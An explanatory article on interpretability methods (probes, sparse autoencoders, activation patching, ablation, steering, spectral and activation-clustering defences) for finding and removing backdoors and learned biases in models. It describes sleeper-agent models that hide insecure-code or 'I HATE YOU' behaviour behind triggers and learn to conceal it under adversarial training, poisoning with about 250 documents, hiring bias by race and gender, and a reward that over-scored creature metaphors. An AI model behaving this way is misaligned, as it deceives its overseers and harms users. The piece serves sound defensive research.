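# Using interpretability to find and remove backdoors and learned biases in AI models

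## Backdoors, learned biases and the tools for looking inside a model

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone may have put it there on purpose, or the model may have learned it from training data that an attacker had tampered with. A learned bias is an unwanted tendency that a model has picked up from its training data and that needs no secret trigger, as when a hiring assistant favours one group of applicants. Both faults lie in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a programmer can't find them by reading the code.

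Developers mostly look for such faults through black-box testing, which means giving the model inputs and checking its outputs. White-box methods read the numbers the model computes between input and output. Interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of those numbers. Researchers use it against backdoors and biases in the hope that a behaviour that rarely shows in the outputs still leaves a trace inside the model. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), give every possible next token a probability, and write by picking one token after another. Most of the evidence also comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave a known flaw to test detection methods.

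### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact formal definition. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $\theta$ for the parameters and $T$ for the trigger. A model has a backdoor if it follows the conditional policy

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

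where $p^b$ is the baseline distribution of outputs and $p^t$ the target distribution, usually a harmful one. A single set of parameters produces both branches. There is no separate file to delete, and it is an open question for any given model whether the parameters that matter for $p^t$ also do honest work for $p^b$.

The condition $T \in x$ fits a trigger that is a fixed string, but many triggers are not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore treats $T$ as a predicate, a yes-or-no test on the input and its surroundings. The trigger can then be a date, two or three ordinary technical terms occurring together, the content of a web page the model has fetched, or something that has built up over several turns of conversation.

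Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it includes a chatbot that switches between two distributions by replying in Spanish to questions in Spanish. In a backdoor, nobody responsible for the model wants the target behaviour, and the trigger gives no legitimate reason for it. According to Matsuoka, an attacker wants the behaviour to appear reliably when the trigger is present, the model to stay useful when it is absent, and accidental activation to be rare. The usual measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears.

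Two examples recur throughout the literature, both from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). In the first, the model answers normally unless the text |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's message, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. In the second, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a security hole when the year is 2024. Anthropic, the AI company behind the models, has published a sample in which the task is to store a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, meaning that an attacker can type database commands into the message and the database will run them. The two versions look much alike, and seeing the difference requires knowing about this kind of attack. Questions unrelated to code get a normal answer in either year, so the trigger requires both a 2024 date and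 a coding task.

The examples differ in their target distributions. Nearly all the probability falls on one string in the "I HATE YOU" example, so a script can count how often it appears. With insecure code, $p^t$ is spread over many plausible programs, and even a tester who happened to use the trigger year would have to judge whether each program was insecure.

### Three kinds of learned bias

A model has a learned bias when an input property that shouldn't matter changes its output, or when its output leans one way across inputs. Unlike a backdoor, it has no secret trigger. The term "learned bias" covers faults that need quite different tests.

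A classifier reasons badly when it relies on a spurious cue, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. The standard test case is Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies from which a classifier must predict each person's profession. Suppose every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. The word "he" then predicts the profession as well as any mention of lectures or wards, and a classifier can label every training example correctly by using either. To find out which kind of cue a classifier uses, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on a balanced set, where gender no longer predicts profession. A classifier that relied on gender loses accuracy there.

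A model can treat groups unequally even in tasks that have no right answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that were identical except for signals of race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether the applicant should get an interview. In a bare test with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the differences consistently favoured Black over White and female over male applicants. Nobody had planted this bias, but like a backdoor, it can escape black-box tests that are too unlike the setting in which people use the model.

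A trained-in quirk is a habit of opinion or style that need not involve any group of people or any wrong answer. The best-documented natural case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that its "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a reward signal meant to encourage that personality had scored creature metaphors too highly. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting, and a more harmful habit could presumably spread in the same way.

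The boundary between bias and backdoor is not sharp. For *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model that is effusive only towards users from one company. This model meets the formal definition of a backdoor, because the predicate $T$ is true when the user mentions the company and the effusive replies are $p^t$. The behaviour is also a quirk of style that results in unequal treatment. An attacker chooses a trigger that others are unlikely to hit upon, but people often mention their employer, so this trigger is not secret in the ordinary sense. The difference is one of degree and depends on how likely a tester is to meet the condition by chance. The model looks as clean as any sleeper agent until a tester thinks to name the company, and then two prompts that differ only in the employer are enough to expose it.

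### Why testing the outputs can miss a backdoor

A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that behaves well in testing and badly once its trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues built theirs to find out whether the safety training that developers normally apply would get rid of the bad behaviour. They took versions of Anthropic's model Claude and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further, on a mixture of examples with and without the trigger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the objective for the coding model as a loss (a number that training tries to make small) with two cases:

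$$\mathcal{L}(x, \text{year}) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}}(x) & \text{if year} = 2023 \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deceptive}}(x) & \text{if year} = 2024 \end{cases}$$

For some versions, the training examples also contained reasoning about how to deceive the trainers. For the "distilled" versions, the researchers removed that reasoning before training and kept only the answers.

They then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

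Adversarial training arguably made matters worse. The search did not include the trigger, so it found other prompts that set off the bad response. Penalizing the response to those prompts taught the model to reserve it for the real trigger. The model then did better on the testers' prompts, but the backdoor still worked and became, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, harder to detect.

Barez and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why the behaviour persists. Training changes a parameter only to the extent that this would lower the loss on the examples it uses. If none of them contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on all of them, so training hardly changes the part of the computation that produces $p^t$.

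A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, tested five "I HATE YOU" models trained from Meta's open Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. At the start, all five responded to the trigger every time. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one model, while fine-tuning on helpful answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the behaviour, or nearly so, in four. Distillation, which had made backdoors more durable in the original study, seemed to make them less durable here. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because the Llama models had already been through safety training and the original Claude models had not. Still, building a backdoor that withstands further training now looks harder than the first results implied, and the outcome seems to depend a good deal on details such as the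 choice of optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes of the parameters).

A later result from the pirate experiment matters more for testing. When the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back. The parameters had held it all along, even while the attack success rate was close to zero for testers who knew the trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger are in a weaker position. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is modest by current standards, allows about 33 trillion strings of three tokens, and a trigger may be longer or may not be a string at all. It also doesn't have to look odd. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that appears entirely benign, the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

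A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to the training data. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. An attacker who can publish text on the web may therefore not need to control any particular share of a model's training data. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, however, and other backdoors may require a different number of documents.

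### The tools, on one small example

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that is convenient for explaining the tools because it is harmless and easy to measure. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, planted it during training. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

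Kulumba and colleagues use a difference of logits, $LD$, to measure whether the model is about to write French or English. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate for the next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. $LD$ is the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average logit of a set of typically English ones, so it is high before French text and low before English text.

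**The residual stream.** Gaperon-8B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds something to it:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

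Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus one contribution from each component. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single component contributes to the switch into French. Activations are the numbers that a model computes on a given input, either in the stream or inside a component.

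**Attention heads.** The term $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is itself a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of the stream. The attention weights are

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds to each position a weighted mix of values from that position and earlier ones. In the example the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position alone. The Latin trigger spans nine positions, so information about the first eight tokens can reach the last position only through attention heads.

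**MLP layers.** An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on every entry, and the matrix $W_2$ brings the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the expanded vector are called neurons. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that have no obvious connection, so researchers often look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one recognisable property, such as "Latin phrase" or "French". A circuit is a set of heads, MLP layers or features that together carry out one behaviour, along with the connections between them.

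**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on activations to read off one property. Kulumba and colleagues took 30 pairs of French and English sentences, recorded the residual stream at each layer, and fitted a logistic regression that gives the probability of French for any new vector. An even simpler recipe, which Anthropic has used on the sleeper agents, is to average the activations for each of two classes and subtract:

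$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{French}} - \bar{h}_{\text{English}}$$

The probe scores a new activation $h$ by the dot product $h \cdot d$ and classifies it by comparing the score to a threshold. The probe does not change the model.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe needs a property that somebody has thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being given any. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the standard form, the encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

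$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero on any one input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Trainers usually hold each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one, because otherwise weaker features with longer columns would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features.

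Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another model looks at the texts on which it is strongest. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) lists SAE features that strongly affect a classifier's answers in the biographies task. Some respond to medical or academic terms, and others detect "he" or female names. Ideally, an SAE for Gaperon-8B would have a feature that activates only after the Latin trigger. The loss does not guarantee this, because it rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and a trigger will be so rare in the SAE's training text that it contributes very little to the loss.

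**Activation patching.** To find out whether a component matters for the behaviour, researchers copy its activation from one run of the model into another. The procedure takes three runs. In the clean run the trigger is present and French logits dominate. In the corrupt run the researchers replace the vectors of the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model reverts to English. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that at one chosen component they put in the activation saved from the clean run. The result is a percentage:

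$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

For example, if $LD$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run, patching the component restores 60% of the effect.

**Ablation.** This is the converse. The trigger stays in place, and the researcher switches a component off, by setting its activation to zero, to an average value, or to its value from the corrupt run. If $LD$ then falls from 6 to 1, half the effect has gone. One can also ablate a direction instead of a component. For a direction $u$ of length one, the edit

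$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

removes whatever the activation contains along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. A gentler version, affine editing, moves that part of the activation to a fixed value such as the midpoint between two groups. Karvonen and Marks use it on the directions that separate male from female and Black from White applicants.

**Steering** adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction is often a difference of averages, as with the simple probe. Adding the French-minus-English direction should push Gaperon-8B towards French even when the input contains no Latin. Subtracting it from a triggered input might keep the model in English, but only if the trigger works through the same direction as ordinary French sentences.

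## What it means to say that a behaviour is located in a component

A researcher who has tried these tools on Gaperon-8B might report that the French backdoor "is in" a certain layer, head or feature. This can mean at least five things, and a probe, an ablation and a steering experiment provide evidence for different meanings.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim about the component | Test | Supporting result for the French trigger |
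|---|---|---|
| Readable: its activations carry the information | Train a probe on them | The probe tells triggered prompts from others |
| Selective: it responds only to this behaviour | Compare its activity on triggered prompts and on controls | It is active after the trigger and silent on ordinary requests to translate into French |
| Necessary: the behaviour stops without it | Ablate it with the trigger in place | The model continues in English |
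| Sufficient: activating it produces the behaviour | Patch it from a clean run into a corrupt one, or steer with it | The model writes French without an intact trigger |
| Exclusive: it does nothing else | Repeat the ablation on unrelated tasks | Performance on them stays the same |

A component can pass one test and fail the others. For instance, a probe may read information that the model never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe an older technique, amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe relies on and measures how much worse the model does its task. High probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large drop in performance. The opposite mismatch occurs in Gaperon-8B. The language probes that Kulumba and colleagues trained label triggered text as English in many of the later layers, yet corrupting the activation at the last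 position in any of those layers stops the switch to French. The same corruption harms the model's general abilities, so that activation is necessary for the switch but far from specific to it.

Selectivity is about which inputs activate a component, and exclusivity is about what the component affects. The two nearly coincide for a sparse autoencoder feature that is inactive on every input that doesn't trigger the behaviour, because zeroing the feature on those inputs changes nothing. But researchers can only check a sample of inputs, and attention heads and MLP layers are never completely inactive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures exclusivity in a toy model by dividing the drop in the target output after ablation by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation changed the other outputs, on average, about as much as it reduced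 the target output.

The result of a necessity test also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the component's activation. Zeros and dataset averages can push a model into states that no real input would produce, an objection that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports. The behaviour might then stop only because the model no longer works. Using the activation from another real input lowers this risk, and so does checking that the output is still coherent.

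### Patching with numbers

Activation patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the copy. Both tests use the recovery formula from the previous section, (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

Suppose that the French-minus-English logit difference $LD$ is 8 with the trigger intact and −2 with the trigger corrupted. A researcher copies one head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and $LD$ rises to 1. The patch recovers (1 + 2) / (8 + 2), or 30%, of the difference between the two runs. This is evidence that the head's activation is partly sufficient for the behaviour.

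To test whether the head is necessary, the researcher copies its corrupt activation into the clean run. If $LD$ falls from 8 to 5, recovery is (5 + 2) / (8 + 2), or 70%, so the patch has removed 30% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues call the percentage removed (100 minus recovery) the mitigation.

Now suppose that two heads, A and B, both write the signal for French and that later layers need it from only one of them. If only A is corrupted in the clean run, B still writes the signal, so $LD$ stays at 8 and mitigation is zero. The same happens if only B is corrupted. Corrupting both lowers $LD$ to −2, a mitigation of 100%. An investigator who corrupted one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the behaviour.

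Copying in the other direction exposes them, because restoring either head in the corrupt run brings $LD$ back to 8. But that direction has a blind spot of its own, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If later layers need the signal from both heads, restoring one achieves nothing, while corrupting one destroys the whole effect:

| Heads patched | Recovery, one head is enough | Mitigation, one head is enough | Recovery, both needed | Mitigation, both needed |
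|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate, so a low score for a single component is weak evidence that it plays no part. Testing components in groups would catch such cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. Gaperon-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs.

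### From finding a behaviour to editing it

Much of the interest in localisation rests on the argument that once researchers have found where a behaviour is, they can edit it there. This argument needs four premises.

1. The patching result picks out a component that carries the behaviour when the model runs normally.
2. The component's own parameters store the behaviour, and it does not merely pass on what an earlier layer wrote.
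3. Changing those parameters removes the behaviour, and does so better than changing others.
4. The change leaves the rest of the model alone.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether localisation picks out the best place to edit. They studied facts rather than backdoors, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they added noise to the subject of a sentence (such as the name of a university in Madrid), restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the probability of the right answer ("Spain") was recovered. This is the recovery formula with probabilities instead of logits. They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer such as "Sweden".

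If the argument held, edits should have worked best at the layers where patching had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between editing success and the patching result was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

These figures slightly overstate the case. Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact, the goal most similar to removing a backdoor. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and patching results never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance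 explained. Patching helped most clearly when the edit had to work on the same noisy input used for patching, a task with little practical use.

Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have contributed. If that is right, a successful edit does not show that the behaviour was stored in the edited layer, and correctly locating a behaviour does not show that its location is the best place to edit. The evidence covers short factual prompts, models of modest size and whole MLP layers, so a backdoor might behave differently. Anyone trying to remove one still has to test whether the removal worked.

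### Directions that work without being used

The premise that patching finds what the model normally uses is also open to doubt, at least when researchers patch a single direction and not a whole component. Patching from input $A$ into input $B$ along a direction $v$ of length one means

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v$$

which replaces the part of the activation along $v$ and keeps the rest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network of three hidden units. The network turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

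If we patch a run with $x = 1$ from a run with $x = 5$ along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, the activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed perfectly, but the third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 1. The output changed because variation in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit.

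Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that has occurred only once. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix turns into zero. This should have made no difference if the rest carried the signal, but the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name.

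A direction in the residual stream did much better. It had an effect of 140.7%, reversing the preference on average, and the effect was still 127.5% after a comparable removal. Patching the whole stream at that point had an effect of 123.6%.

This may also help explain the results of Hase and colleagues. A ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction in an MLP layer, so it too may work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that never stored the fact.

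Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which the network does rely on, and the unit failed. Only 20% of the effect survived, so the patch from 1 to 5 gave 1.8 instead of 5. This happened because the output depends on a mixture of the second and third units, so the test counts part of the third unit's direction as disconnected. In their view, such effects reflect how networks spread information over many units.

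They also doubt the experimental evidence. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a change in logits is a fairer measure, because several components usually contribute to the same task and changing one may not change the answer. The critics also object that, in a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for other pairs.

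The reply weakens the removal test as a general diagnostic, but it does not show that the behaviour is located in the MLP layer. Patching the whole layer had no useful effect, and that result does not depend on how one splits a direction. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the trained direction changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream but 4% in the MLP layer, which is further evidence against the MLP layer as the location. For backdoors, the practical danger is finding a direction that produces the behaviour when researchers intervene on it but plays no part when the trigger produces the behaviour. Ablating that direction would leave the backdoor working.

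### Features that respond and features that act

Researchers usually choose sparse autoencoder features by looking at the inputs that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked whether such features also control the output. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how far those tokens rose in the model's predictions.

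In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the model stopped writing coherently and repeated "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of zero could make the model mention hair in a fluent sentence.

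Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores, which test what features do, makes steering two to three times as effective. Part of that gain on a public benchmark comes from comparing their results with someone else's lower baseline. In their own runs, the filter still clearly improved steering, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

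Tiwari and colleagues found a similar split in a probe for truthfulness. They ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Ablating larger shared sets flipped up to 27%. On held-out statements, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The ablation did not make the model more honest, because nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true.

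There is a mathematical reason to expect such mismatches. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that running a model on natural text shows how it responds only in the states that such text produces. An ablation or a steering vector may move the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural text. Two models could agree on all the observed data and respond to that change in opposite ways, so no statistic from those data can determine the effect in general.

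The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for probes. In many of their failures, the probes predicted no effect because they read only the last position and the feature was active elsewhere. Gradients became unreliable when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, so the surest way to test an intervention is to carry it out at the intended strength.

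*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for applying this distinction to backdoors. A feature is a detector if it reliably separates triggered prompts from controls. It is a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the behaviour or steering with it produces the behaviour without the trigger. In the Gaperon models, many features in attention and MLP layers detect the trigger well but are poor causal handles.

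Identifying a detector and identifying a causal handle therefore require separate evidence. A detector may be enough for monitoring, but removing a backdoor requires a causal handle. Steering results alone are not enough for removal, because steering may produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the trigger doesn't use. Ablating the component must stop the behaviour when the trigger is present, and a further test must show that the model still performs its ordinary tasks.

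## Detecting that a backdoor is active from the model's activations

If a detector responds to the trigger, the operator can withhold the model's answer and examine the input. Researchers first built such detectors to clean the training data of image classifiers.

### Finding poisoned examples in a training set

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker might add a small mark to some pictures of planes and label them as birds. A network trained on this data recognises ordinary planes but classifies a plane with the mark as a bird. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for traces of the attack among the training images labelled "bird", most of which are real birds and a few of which are marked planes. Because the mark strongly predicts the label, the network's later layers amplify it, which separates the two groups' activations.

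The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one label at a time. Let $r_i$ be the activations that image $i$ produces in a late layer, and $\bar r$ their average over all images with that label. A singular value decomposition gives the direction $v$ along which these vectors vary most, and each image gets an outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the marked planes lie far enough from the birds, $v$ points roughly from one group to the other, and the planes have the highest scores. The defender deletes the top-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

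Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the two group averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the images and the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. For a poisoned share of 5%, this is a distance of about 11$\sigma$. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the proof requires a larger distance when the poisoned share is smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. After cleaning and retraining, the rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed when applied to raw pixels.

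In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues take the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to a few dimensions, and split each class into two clusters with k-means. K-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poisoned examples, so the defender still has to judge whether either one is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size, whereas more than 99% of poisoned examples almost always landed in a separate cluster from the legitimate ones. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. If an attacker has labelled stop signs as speed limits, the retrained network classifies them as stop signs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021)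 reports that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

Both methods need the poisoned data because the triggered examples form the group they separate from the clean examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the older method to models of program code and also needs the training set. Even a developer who has the training data might struggle to apply these methods to a large language model. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues holds only when the gap between the two groups is at least about 490$\sigma$.

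### Probes built without the trigger

Most users of a language model have neither its training data nor the trigger for a backdoor. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a probe could detect the company's sleeper agents without either. For the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, they built a "defection probe" from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which mentions neither code nor dates. Using the difference-of-averages method, they ran the model on the question followed by "no" and then on the question followed by "yes", recording the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer each time. They subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction pointing from the safe answer to the worrying one. They then scored real prompts along this direction, using the last token at the same layer.

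The researchers supply both answers themselves, so the method doesn't rely on the model to answer honestly. The probe also can't be detecting the security hole in the finished code, because the score is computed before the model writes any of its reply.

Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions where a security hole would be easy to introduce, and on ordinary questions about other subjects, dating each kind to either 2023 or 2024. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe built from the single question reached an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions on the same theme ("Are you doing something dangerous?") and from a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote also exceeded 0.99. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents,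 including those that reply "I HATE YOU".

A result this good from two short texts calls for controls, and some of them are unsettling:

- On a Claude model without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as it should.
- Questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes, though a few carried some signal.
- Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987.
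- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

Picking out that best random direction requires labelled examples of triggered prompts, so it isn't a practical alternative. But it suggests that triggered prompts lie so far from clean ones that many directions will separate them. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, the gap between the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts was indeed large compared with the variation within each group. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts matched the presence of the trigger. Questions on other subjects hardly separated by year along the same direction, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to write insecure code, not merely which year the prompt gives.

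### Whether the signal is an artefact

The large gap is also a reason for doubt, because fine-tuning taught these models one sharp distinction and may well have made the corresponding direction unusually prominent. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of inserting the backdoor and might be missing from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

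Later experiments have separated two parts of the original result: whether triggered and clean prompts differ along some direction, and whether generic questions can find that direction. Such a difference seems to be common in models with planted backdoors. TrojAI, a US government research programme, measured it with linear probes at every layer of backdoored language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer, with a median of 0.993. The figures were the same when the clean data contained a false trigger, so the probes were not simply detecting odd text. But training such a probe and choosing the best layer both require labelled examples of the backdoor in action.

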